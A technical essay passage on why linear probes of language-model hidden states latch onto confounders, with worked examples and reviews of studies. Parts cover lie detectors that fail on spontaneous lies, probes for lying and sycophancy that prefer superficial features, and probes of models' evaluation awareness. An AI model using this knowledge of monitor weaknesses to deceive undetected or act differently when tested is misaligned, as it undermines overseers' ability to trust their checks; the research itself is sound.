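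A probe that detects only code has weights (1, 0), and its pattern (again without the division) is (1.1, 1). A probe that detects only Spanish has weights (0, 1) and the pattern (1, 1.1). The two probes share no features, but their patterns are nearly identical. Spanish appears in the first pattern only because Spanish passages in this dataset are always code.

Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that when two processes in brain data are correlated, the map for one will typically highlight the other as well. They add that no analysis of the data can reveal whether the correlation is natural or comes from a badly designed experiment. They don't consider the map wrong, since the two processes really are statistically dependent. That is reasonable if a neuroscientist wants to know where a process can be detected. But because the pattern also highlights correlated processes, it is close to useless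 on confounded data for telling whether a probe depends on a confounder.

The pattern becomes informative when all four combinations of code and language are equally common in the data. The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are then zero, and the patterns become (1.1, 0) for the code detector and (0, 1.1) for the Spanish detector. But anyone who has passages of all four kinds can measure the dependence directly.

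### Scaling, duplicated dimensions and sparse weights

In the toy example, each feature had its own dimension, so the raw weights would have correctly shown which features mattered. Features in real hidden states are not separated this way, and the ranking of the weights depends on choices that have little to do with which features matter.

The most basic of these choices is the scale. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 50 and a weight of 0.1, and another has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 2. The second weight is 20 times as large. After standardising, a step of 1 means one standard deviation, so the equivalent weights are 5 and 1, and the first dimension looks more important. The original and standardised weights give every passage the same score.

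Such differences in scale occur in real models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. With a raw weight of 0.1, a typical fluctuation would change the logit by about 0.01 in the first model and 6 to 8 in the second. Standardised weights are usually better to compare, but they still can't be interpreted individually when dimensions are correlated.

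If two dimensions are exact copies, a weight of 2 on one of them gives the same logit as a weight of 1 on each. An L2 penalty sums squared weights, so it is 4 for the first arrangement and 2 for the second, and minimizing it spreads the weight evenly. A feature spread over hundreds of correlated dimensions can therefore have a large effect without any single large weight. An L1 penalty sums absolute weights, so it is 2 for both arrangements. If the dimensions are near-copies, an L1 penalty typically drives one of the weights to exactly zero, and chance variation in the sample determines which.

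Researchers like L1 penalties because they leave a short list of nonzero weights, which looks like an explanation. Gao and colleagues (2025) used an L1 probe to identify a small set of neurons associated with hallucination, meaning confident but false answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B to test how far one such list can be trusted. Their features were the contributions of 348,160 neurons in the feedforward networks, rather than the dimensions of one hidden state. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time.

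The probes kept between 4 and 9 neurons. Detection worked well on trivia questions (AUROC 0.811) and biomedical questions (0.974), but less well on web searches (0.628). Cavus and colleagues then checked whether the chosen neurons were special, using a new run for the trivia questions.

| Question set | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled fits | Also top-ranked under an L2 penalty |
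|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

"Strongly correlated" means a correlation with an absolute value above 0.7. The overlap is the number of neurons that both fits select divided by the number that at least one selects, averaged over pairs of fits to resampled data. For two lists of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six.

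Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had close substitutes that the probe had not selected, and changing the penalty replaced most of the selected neurons. The probes for biomedical questions and web searches selected no neurons in common, yet the probe trained on web searches reached an AUROC of 0.809 on the biomedical questions. The probes evidently found a real signal that many neurons share. Cavus and colleagues conclude that detecting a behaviour is different from locating it. They tested only two closely related models, and they describe their cut-offs as rules of thumb.

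A probe's list of neurons can mislead in either direction about spurious dependence. A neuron known to respond to Spanish may be on a code probe's list because it stands in for a correlated neuron that responds to something else, and a probe with no such neuron on its list may still be getting the language from elsewhere. Labeling a probe's largest weights by what their neurons respond to has the same two problems.

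### The dot product with a confounder's shift

It is better to measure how much the score changes when the confounder changes and the concept does not than to interpret individual weights. For a linear probe, this change can be calculated exactly.

Take an English prose passage with hidden state h, and translate it into Spanish, which gives the hidden state h′. The passage is still prose, so the target concept has not changed. The logits are w·h + b and w·h′ + b. The bias cancels, and the change in the logit is

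z′ − z = w·(h′ − h)

Averaging over many passages gives the mean change

w·δ

where δ is the mean of h′ − h, the average shift in the hidden state. If there are no matched pairs, δ can be the average hidden state of Spanish prose minus that of English prose, provided the two sets are otherwise comparable.

Here is a small example with three dimensions. The probe has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), and going from English to Spanish shifts prose by δ = (0.5, −1, 1) on average. Then

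w·δ = 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

The probe gives an English recipe with a logit of −2 a probability of 0.12 of being code. The same recipe in Spanish has a logit of about 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, so the probe wrongly classifies it as code at the usual threshold.

We can judge whether 2.5 is large by comparing it with the effect of the concept itself. If going from prose to code in the same language shifts the hidden state by (1, 0, 2), the logit rises by 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so language has five sixths of the effect of code. This ratio is more informative than the raw number because the growing weights of an unpenalised probe inflate every logit.

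If the second weight changes from −1 to 1.5, the effect of language becomes 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0, while the effect of code is still 3. The second dimension responds only to language, and its weight is now larger. Someone reading only the weights would conclude that the probe's dependence on language had grown, when it has disappeared. The second dimension plays the same role here as the heartbeat channel in Haufe and colleagues' example, with language in place of the heartbeat.

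The dot product also avoids the problems of scale and duplication. Standardising divides the shift in each dimension by its standard deviation and multiplies the weight by the same number, so their product stays the same as long as both are in the same units. If two dimensions are exact copies, they shift together, so the dot product is the same however the probe divides the weight between them.

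Estimating δ, the shift from a change in language with the concept held fixed, requires passages from the crossed cells, which the training set may lack. The shift also has to isolate the confounder. Machine-translated recipes may differ from the originals in style as well as language, and δ will include both differences. The mean change in score can also hide opposing effects. If Spanish raises the score of recipes and lowers the score of news reports by the same amount, the mean change is zero, so it is worth looking at the spread of w·(h′ − h) too, and at code and prose separately.

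### Accurate probes that learned the surroundings

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, investigated how much ordinary probes rely on correlated features in practice. They tested ResNet50, an image classifier rather than a language model. They used unpenalized logistic regression probes to detect 148 kinds of object, training each probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. Every training set was perfectly separable.

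For each object, they then trained a second probe without any images of that object. For horses, they ran the first probe on images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They trained the second probe to distinguish these 50 from ordinary images without horses, then tested it on images of real horses. Across the 148 objects, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy and the originals 81%, where guessing gives 50%.

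The second probes show that correlated features are enough for a respectable score, but they don't quite show that the original probes relied on them. The weight vectors of the original and second probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, but some of that similarity comes from the design, because the second probe's training examples were selected using the first. Some false alarms may also contain things that look like the object, such as a cow in place of a horse.

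A separate test comes closer to measuring dependence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random one that lacked the object. The accuracy of the standard probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, though part of the drop may be because the pasted images look odd. The accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell much less, from 63.3% to 59.0%, so the pasted images still contained some usable evidence of the object.

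For each image, they also computed the absolute value of the dot product between the weight vector and the shift in the network's activations, after scaling both vectors to length 1. They subtracted the average from 1, so that a perfectly robust probe scores 1. On replaced backgrounds the standard probes scored 0.938, even though their accuracy had dropped almost to chance. The scaling probably explains the high score. In a space with very many dimensions, two vectors are usually close to perpendicular, so their scaled dot product is close to 0, but even a small overlap with a large shift can move the probe's output across the decision threshold. The unscaled product, compared with the effect of the concept, would be harder to misread.

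It is unknown how far the numbers apply to language models, though the setting resembles much probing work in having few examples, many dimensions and perfect separation.

### The difference of class means

If logistic regression produces such awkward weights, one could skip the fitting and use the difference between the class means as the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this direction, which depends only on the centres of the classes, with the logistic regression weights, which come from optimising classification over all the training examples.

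*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied simple true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models, makes the best-known case for the simpler direction, the difference of means. It considers a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an independently varying feature along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. As in the heartbeat example, logistic regression tilts its weight vector away from the second direction to cancel the interference, so the vector no longer points along the truth direction. In the difference of means, the other feature averages out and the truth direction remains.

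Marks and Tegmark supported the argument by shifting hidden states along each direction and checking whether the model then treated false statements as true. When the probes were trained on statements like "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", the difference-of-means direction moved the 13-billion-parameter model's output 77% of the way from false to true, while the logistic regression direction moved it only 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were nearly equal, at 58% and 55%. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate in the larger models.

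More recent work supports using the two directions for different purposes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* constructs a continuous range of directions between them and finds that, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for changing a model's behaviour lies closer to the difference of means than the best direction for classification does.

None of this makes the difference of means safe from confounders. Marks and Tegmark's main argument concerns a feature that varies independently of the label, and a confounder by definition does not. Suppose that a share p₊ of the positive examples and a share p₋ of the negative ones have the confounder, and that it always shifts the hidden state by δ. Then

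μ₊ − μ₋ = (shift due to the concept) + (p₊ − p₋) δ

Language, the confounder, contributes nothing to the direction if the code and the prose have equal shares of Spanish. If all the code is Spanish and all the prose is English, p₊ − p₋ is 1 and the direction includes the full language shift.

Marks and Tegmark considered correlated features separately. In true statements about cities, the city and country are closely associated, such as Beijing and China, so a probe could learn association instead of truth. Negation reverses this relation, so "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false even though the city and country are associated. Pooling the two kinds of statement brings p₊ − p₋ for association close to zero. It also improved accuracy on other datasets, chiefly on other negated statements. This improvement came from the data, not the choice of direction, so logistic regression could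 also benefit from pooling.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' results suggest the same. Their difference-of-means probes fell from 80.4% to 53.5% accuracy when the backgrounds changed, doing slightly worse than logistic regression. Extra training data made the logistic probes more accurate but not the difference-of-means probes, a difference the researchers attribute to averaging. If a confounder is present in 99 of 100 positive examples and in none of the negatives, the difference of means includes 99% of the shift the confounder causes. Logistic regression can give the one exception far more influence, because each example changes the weights in proportion to the probe's error on it.

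## Why training gives weight to a confounder

Exceptions can correct a probe only if they appear in the training set. The set of Spanish code and English prose has no English code or Spanish prose, so how much the probe relies on each feature depends on how far that feature shifts the hidden states. A few exceptions are not always enough to correct the probe, and a feature that never varies in training can also cause errors.

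### A confounder that always accompanies the label

Suppose again that the first dimension of the hidden state encodes whether the text is code or prose, and the second encodes its language. Spanish code sits at (a, b) and English prose at (−a, −b), with no noise. Here a is the size of the shift due to code, and b is the size of the shift due to Spanish.

Training starts from weights of zero and adds a multiple of (y − p)h for each example. A Spanish code passage adds a multiple of (1 − p)(a, b). An English prose passage has label 0, so it adds a multiple of −p(−a, −b), which equals p(a, b). Every update therefore points along (a, b). An L2 penalty shortens the weight vector without changing its direction, so the final weights are k(a, b) for some positive k, however long training lasts.

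English code, from one of the crossed cells, sits at (a, −b). Its logit is k(a² − b²), whereas Spanish code gets k(a² + b²). (The bias is zero if the classes are the same size.) Relative to the Spanish code in the training set, English code therefore scores

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

With a = 1 and b = 2, this is −3/5, or −0.6. If the probe gives Spanish code a logit of 5, it gives English code a logit of −3, or a 0.05 probability of being code. It gives Spanish prose a logit of 3, or a 0.95 probability of being code. The probe is confidently wrong in both crossed cells, even though a third of its total weight is on the code dimension.

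The shifts appear squared because each one affects the score in two ways. A larger language shift gives the language dimension more weight in training and moves each new Spanish passage further along that dimension, so doubling the shift quadruples its effect on the score.

Other weight vectors would fit the training data equally well. The table compares three that all give Spanish code a logit of 1 and English prose a logit of −1.

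| Probe | Weights | Squared length of weights | Logit for English code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Language only | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | −1 |
| Blend | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.6 |

All three probes have the same training loss, but the blend has the smallest weights, so an L2 penalty favours it. The penalty on the probe the builder wanted is five times as large. Without a penalty, gradient descent still produces weights in the blend's direction, because every update points that way.

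Standardising would remove this probe's bias towards language. Dividing the first dimension by a and the second by b makes both shifts equal to 1, so the crossed examples get a logit of 0. This works only because each feature has its own single dimension. If code shifts 100 standardised dimensions by 1 each and language shifts 400 others by 1 each, the squared lengths of the two shifts are 100 and 400, and English code scores −0.6 again.

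The same algebra works for features spread over any number of dimensions. Let u be the vector by which code shifts the hidden state and v the vector for Spanish, with prose and English shifting it by −u and −v. The training examples are at u + v and −(u + v), so the weights are k(u + v). English code is at u − v, and its logit is

k(u + v)·(u − v) = k(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)

The terms containing u·v cancel, so the feature with the longer shift has more influence on the probe's output, even if the two directions overlap. Noise within the classes can reverse this order. Logistic regression gives less weight to noisy directions, so a confounder with a large but erratic shift can have less influence than a concept with a smaller, steadier one.

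### When the concept alone would be enough

A probe can give weight to a confounder even when the training set contains crossed examples and the concept separates the classes perfectly, so that using the confounder doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

Their Lemma 3.1 concerns the maximum-margin classifier, which an unpenalised logistic regression approaches on separable data. It makes these assumptions:

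- The hidden states stay fixed and have their centre at zero, so the classifier needs no bias.
- Some dimensions respond to the concept and the rest respond to other features, with no dimension responding to both.
- The concept dimensions alone separate the classes perfectly.
- Among the training examples closest to the boundary of the best concept-only classifier, the other dimensions alone also separate the classes.

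Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin classifier on all the dimensions gives some weight to the other features. The last assumption, which is how Kumar and colleagues define spurious correlation here, requires the correlation to hold only for the examples nearest the boundary. For examples further away, the confounder can be useless or even misleading.

The proof starts from the concept-only classifier and tilts its weight vector slightly towards the confounder without changing its length. Tilting by a small angle θ (in radians) multiplies the concept's contribution to each score by cos θ, which reduces it by a fraction of about θ²/2. The weight on the confounder grows roughly in proportion to θ. With θ = 0.1, the concept's contribution falls by 0.5%, while the confounder's weight reaches 10% of the vector's length. If the tilt is small enough, the examples nearest the boundary therefore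 move further from it. Other examples may move closer, but they remain further away than the original smallest distance. The smallest distance has increased, so the concept-only classifier did not have the maximum margin.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the training set now has all four kinds of passage, but the crossed ones are extreme. The English code might be long functions with hardly any comments, and the Spanish code might be short snippets surrounded by a lot of text.

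| Passage | Hidden state | Distance from boundary with weights (1, 0) | Distance from boundary with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| English prose | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| English code | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Spanish prose | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |

The clean weights (1, 0) and the weights (0.5, 0.5) both classify everything correctly. The clean weights have a margin of 1, and the other weights have a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. Training towards the maximum margin therefore puts equal weight on language and code.

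The difference matters for a short English snippet at (1, −1), whose code signal is as strong as that of the Spanish snippets. The clean probe gives it a logit of 1, and the second probe gives it 0. The second probe misclassifies a snippet at (0.8, −1) as prose, even though its training data included English code, because all of that code was easy to classify.

Adding a million more passages of the same English code at (3, −1) would leave the maximum-margin weights unchanged, while adding a single snippet at (1, −1) would bring them back to (1, 0). For a probe trained with a penalty or a limited number of steps, the number of examples also matters.

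The usual metrics can miss this kind of dependence even when the test set covers all four cells. Klein (2026) illustrates this in *Decodability Is Not Validity* by comparing two scores, T and T + 0.5N, where T is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and N is the same for the confounder. The second score gives positives 1 or 1.5 and negatives 0 or 0.5. Every positive still ranks above every negative, so both scores have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when the confounder changes.

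Lemma 3.1 does not quantify the confounder's weight, and real hidden states rarely divide into separate blocks of dimensions. Kumar and colleagues also prove, as a partial converse, that if the concept occupies a single dimension, the maximum-margin classifier uses the other features only when they separate the nearest examples. In that case, whether a probe uses the confounder depends on a few borderline examples, which a correlation over the whole dataset could easily fail to describe.

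### Finding a concept that is absent

The lemma assumes that the hidden states contain the concept. Kumar and colleagues also tested the case where the hidden states don't contain it, using ordinary cross-entropy training instead of an explicit maximum-margin objective.

In one test, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, to recognise contradictions in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may contradict the first. Contradictions in this dataset often contain negation words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing", but they used only examples without such words. Fine-tuning therefore did not require the model to distinguish sentences with negation words from sentences without them. They then froze the model and trained a probe to predict from its hidden states whether a sentence contained a negation word.

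When contradiction and negation were uncorrelated in the probing data, the probe's accuracy on negation was about 50%, as it should be if information about negation is absent. Its accuracy rose with the correlation, which is easy to explain if the probe was detecting contradiction. If the two labels agree on 90% of the examples, a perfect contradiction detector is also 90% accurate at predicting negation.

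The same pattern appeared in an artificial dataset where the label was whether a sentence contained number words and the concept was the sentence's length. In a further run, the hidden states did contain the concept, and the probe was about 94.5% accurate without any correlation. Adding correlation raised the accuracy further, which would make a researcher more confident for the wrong reason.

Confounding can therefore mislead researchers about what the hidden states contain, as well as which features the probe uses. The RoBERTa probe could predict negation on the correlated data, but this does not show that the hidden states encode negation separately from contradiction. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports related cases in newer models, where linear probes predict one numerical attribute from representations that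 mainly encode another. These cross-predictions grow stronger with model size in the Llama family, but larger Qwen models separate the attributes better.

Kumar and colleagues focused mainly on methods that use a probe to remove a concept from a model. These methods can delete the wrong information if the probe has learned the wrong feature.

### The sample's correlation and the natural one

Klein's experiments suggest that an accidental correlation between a confounder and the concept in the training sample is enough for the probe to give the confounder weight. A researcher who considers only confounders that naturally accompany the concept could therefore miss some.

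Klein trained several kinds of linear probes, including logistic regression and the difference of class means, on hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to detect negative sentiment in Amazon reviews. There were two possible confounders, negation words and first-person words such as "I" and "my". Negation words naturally accompany negative sentiment, appearing in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones. First-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). For each feature, Klein then drew training samples in which it appeared in 90% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones.

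Klein measured the probes' reliance on each feature using edits meant to add or remove only that feature. First-person edits typically moved the score by 12 to 17% of the gap between negative and positive reviews, compared with 5 to 6% for negation edits. This comparison is slightly unfair to first-person words, because changing "not good" to "bad" may also sharpen the opinion. A better measure is the increase in each feature's influence from balanced to correlated training, which was 11 to 16 percentage points for first-person words and 9 to 11 for negation. By either measure, first-person words gained at least as much influence as negation, despite having no natural connection to sentiment.

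With balanced training data, the systematic effect nearly vanished for both features. Klein also trained probes for whether a restaurant review praised the service, with the reviewer's opinion of the food as the confounder. But even after balanced training, some of the Qwen probes moved by up to 28% of the class gap when the opinion of the food changed.

A confounder can influence a probe even when it is uncorrelated with the label in the training data, because the directions for the two features can overlap. In these hidden states, the directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. A difference-of-means probe trained on balanced data has weights proportional to the service shift u, so adding the food shift v to a hidden state changes the probe's score in proportion to u·v, which is far from zero when the directions overlap this much. Logistic regression can correct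 for the overlap by tilting its weights away from the food direction, as in Marks and Tegmark's argument about interfering features, but a strong regularization penalty limits the correction.

### A feature that never varies in training

Collecting only English passages prevents language from correlating with the label, because the language never changes. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) describes a way such a constant feature could still cause problems.

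The exclusive or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. A probe for true statements might be trained only on statements without the word "not". In this training set, the XOR of "the statement is true" and "the statement contains 'not'" always has the same value as "the statement is true". In statements that do contain "not", the XOR and the truth of the statement have opposite values. If the hidden states encode both, the probe can fit the training labels using either one.

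Whether language models encode such combinations was an open question. A linear probe cannot compute the XOR of two features from those features alone. If the four combinations of their values sit at the corners of a square, XOR is true at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates those from the other two. For a linear probe to detect XOR, the hidden states would have to vary along an additional direction. Marks thought it absurd that models would do this for arbitrary features, partly because N features have about 2^N possible XORs. When Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that models often did, Marks ran an experiment to prove him wrong.

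Marks used statements like "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on layer 14 activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared, though a model has no obvious reason to track this. The same happened with other arbitrary pairs, such as whether a text ended in "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

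This threatens probes in a way that the formula for perfect confounding makes precise. During training, the XOR is a confounder that always accompanies the label. If truth shifts the hidden state by a and the XOR shifts it by x along a perpendicular direction, a statement with "not" gets a score of

(a² − x²) / (a² + x²)

relative to the training examples. If the shifts are equal, the score is 0 and the probe can do no better than guess. Because training and test data nearly always differ in some feature, one would expect linear probes to fail almost everywhere outside their training data.

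In Marks's experiment, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, although transfer from ordinary to negated statements was worse. The most plausible explanation is that XORs cause much smaller shifts than basic features. Marks considered this explanation, and several replies to the post supported it. "Not" and "Alice" showed up in the first and third principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, while their XOR became visible only after the fifth. If the XOR's shift is a third as large as the concept's, the formula gives 0.8, so the probe loses only a fifth of its score.

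*Compressed Computation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a toy network that computes the AND of its inputs. A linear probe can read both the plain inputs and their XORs from the network, but it needs larger weights to read an XOR. Over the network's four groups of neurons, the weight vector for an XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a plain input, so its L2 penalty is nearly six times as large. A regularised probe would therefore tend to favour the plain feature.

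Why models encode XORs is less clear. One commenter suggested that if the same attention heads help compute two features, each feature may be computed slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect that difference. Marks found that shuffling LLaMA's weights removed the XOR, with accuracy staying at or below 75%, which a probe can reach by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present. In another commenter's test, however, small random networks produced readable XORs if their inputs contained some duplication. A third commenter tried to replicate the main result on a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and got no more than 75% on the XOR, but had low confidence in the result.

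One commenter also argued that this is ordinary spurious correlation rather than a new problem, since the concept and the XOR go together in the training data. Marks accepted the description but thought the problem was harder to fix, because a researcher can add Spanish passages to balance the language but cannot balance every logical combination of every feature that a model encodes. Marks's point seems right, but it matters only if the XOR shifts are large, and both expected them to be small.

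### A contest between 37 features

When confounding is perfect, the algebra predicts that the feature with the larger shift gets more weight. The 2026 experiment that supplied the Spanish code and English prose makes it possible to check this across many features.

The experiment covered 37 binary features of a passage. Some concern style, such as language, hedging and first-person voice. Others concern content, such as lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim). The rest are mechanical marks, such as a planted emoji, text in capitals, and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits. The 37 features form 666 pairs, and for 663 of them it was possible to write passages with both features, with neither, and with each one alone. The experimenter trained on each of these 663 pairs in both orientations, for instance Spanish code against English prose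 and then English code against Spanish prose, which gave 1,326 contests.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right features. Both classes used the same topics. The main classifiers were a linear probe on Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states, averaged over the passage, and Qwen3-1.7B itself, with all its weights fine-tuned to answer X or Y. Another probe used only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer.

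Each classifier was trained on two cells and tested on the two crossed cells. The result of each comparison is the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the other. In the worked example, the logits are −3 for English code and 3 for Spanish prose, so the result is 3 in favour of language over code.

The experimenter then gave each feature a single number, its strength, so that the difference between two features' strengths matched the result of their contest as closely as possible. This works like an Elo rating in chess. A feature with a strength of 9 should beat one with a strength of 4 by 5. To test the strengths, the experimenter left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths and predicted the missing result.

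| | Probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to held-out pairs (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Held-out winners predicted correctly | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Rank correlation of strengths with four other models | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82–0.92 |

Features almost never beat each other in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. A single number per feature could not have captured such circles. The comparison with other models used only 100 pairs, but it covered three model families and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

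For the probe, the strengths closely tracked the size of each feature's average shift in the hidden states, measured with the other feature balanced. Unusual features such as a planted random string and text in capitals also fitted the pattern. The algebra from the perfectly confounded case explains this. The probe follows the feature with the larger ‖u‖², so the squared length of the shift acts as the feature's strength. The match is only approximate because real features don't simply add together, but the probe's strong penalty kept its weights close to the difference of class means.

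The algebra also predicts that reversing a pair makes no difference. If the training set contains English code and Spanish prose, the weights are k(u − v), and Spanish code at u + v gets the same score, k(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²). In practice, reversing a pair sometimes changed which feature the model learned, but almost only for fine-tuned models. For example, a model trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but with the moods swapped it learned confidence.

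Leetspeak and language, which affect a passage from beginning to end, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest, and lying and sycophancy ranked near the bottom at every layer. The results were broadly similar in a 27-billion-parameter model, although harmfulness was relatively stronger. So if the lies in a training set happen to be in the first person, a probe trained to detect lying will probably detect the first person.

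Making the lies more blatant barely changes which feature the probe follows. In one rewritten passage, clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides and full moons eliminate them. Intensifying the losing feature in this way moved the probe's log-odds by an average of 0.22, in contests whose margins were often between 5 and 20, and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. It moved the fine-tuned model's log-odds by about 3.7. A probe trained on balanced data might still detect lies, because a low strength means only that a probe tends to prefer other features when they predict the label equally well.

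The ranking for fine-tuned models differed noticeably from the probe's, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Planted strings were much stronger in fine-tuning than their small average shifts would suggest. The experimenter guesses that a fine-tuned model can use attention to pick out a single informative token, whereas averaging over the passage dilutes it. In line with this, shifts measured at the last token before the model's answer predicted the fine-tuning strengths better, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

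The two methods also responded differently to instructions. The experimenter put a description of the intended feature before each passage, such as an instruction to classify by the number of specific figures and ignore everything else. This moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in the large majority of cases. The averaged probe barely moved, although attention could have carried the instruction into the hidden states of the passage. The instruction changed the model's answer but had little effect on how the model encoded the passage, and the probe learned only from that encoding and the labels. However, when two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same answer.

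An automated research system and an AI coding assistant did much of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The experimenter thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The biggest worry is the generated passages, which were only spot-checked. Differences in length, topic and layout predicted the winners at or barely above chance, but a predictor based on word counts alone got about 67% right. This may be because features such as language and code have their own vocabularies. The ratings also worked less well with six correlated features than with two. Probes and fine-tuned models agreed less, and how much less depended on the layer the probe read.

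## Testing whether a probe depends on a confounder

The test data may already contain a few texts that break the usual pairing of label and confounder. If not, researchers can write such texts, edit existing ones, or test the probe on data from another source, where the confounder may be related to the label differently. All of these approaches have revealed dependence on a confounder in probes that performed very well on ordinary test data, but they can also miss a dependence or indicate one that doesn't exist.

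### Accuracy on the minority group

Suppose 95% of the test passages are Spanish code or English prose, and the other 5% are English code or Spanish prose. A probe that correctly classifies 99% of the common passages and 60% of the rare ones still has an overall accuracy of 97%. The simplest test is therefore to compute accuracy on only the rare passages, which Kumar and colleagues call the minority group.

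An accuracy of 60% does not by itself show that the probe relies on language, because the rare passages could simply be harder. Kumar and colleagues allow for this by comparing the probe with a "clean" probe that doesn't use the confounder. They define the spuriousness score as

ψ = |1 − (probe's minority accuracy) / (clean probe's minority accuracy)|

If the clean probe gets 90% of the rare passages right, then ψ = |1 − 0.60/0.90| = 0.33. ψ is 0 for a probe that does as well as the clean one and 1 for a pure Spanish detector, which gets every rare passage wrong.

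The clean probe is trained on a subset of the data in which the confounder has only one value. For the code probe, this could be the English passages, where language can't predict the label. But English code is scarce by assumption, so there may not be enough to train on. The clean probe may also do badly on Spanish prose because it has never seen any Spanish. If that lowered its minority accuracy to 70%, the original probe's score would fall from 0.33 to 0.14 even though the original probe hadn't changed. The clean probe also controls only for language, so if the English code is mostly longer than the English prose, it may have learned to use length.

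Kumar and colleagues checked the score on an artificial dataset where they could edit the spurious feature directly and measure how much a classifier's predicted probability changed. The score and the change in probability had a correlation of 0.83. This is reassuring, but it comes from one dataset with very simple features.

The score is imprecise when there are few minority examples. With 50 of them, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a ψ of 0.33 could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.48. It also helps to measure accuracy separately on the two rare groups, since 60% overall could mean 100% on English code and 20% on Spanish prose. Accuracy changes only when a logit crosses the threshold, so ψ can be 0 even if translating a passage into Spanish always raises its logit.

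A recent lie detector shows why the comparison with a clean probe matters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for its detector on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. In over 90% of the deceptive test responses, the model had received an added instruction to deceive. On spontaneous lies, told without that instruction, AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the version of the detector. The detector may have learned to recognise the effects of the instruction, but the spontaneous lies are also subtler, according to the paper. Training a detector only on responses without such instructions would help separate these explanations. If it did equally badly on spontaneous lies, their subtlety would be the likelier cause.

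### Crossing the concept with the confounder

If the rare combinations are missing, researchers have to create them. Devbunova did this for her probe of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options after the question, so the probe could detect the layout instead of the test.

After matching the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat messages, Devbunova added the two missing combinations. For deployment prompts in a benchmark layout, she used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For free-form evaluation prompts, she used the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about dialogue. The table shows how often two logistic regression probes classified each kind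 of prompt as "evaluation". She trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, and the paired probe on all four kinds.

| Prompts | Intended context | Layout | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| ShareGPT messages | deployment | free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
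| MuTual opening lines | evaluation | free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |

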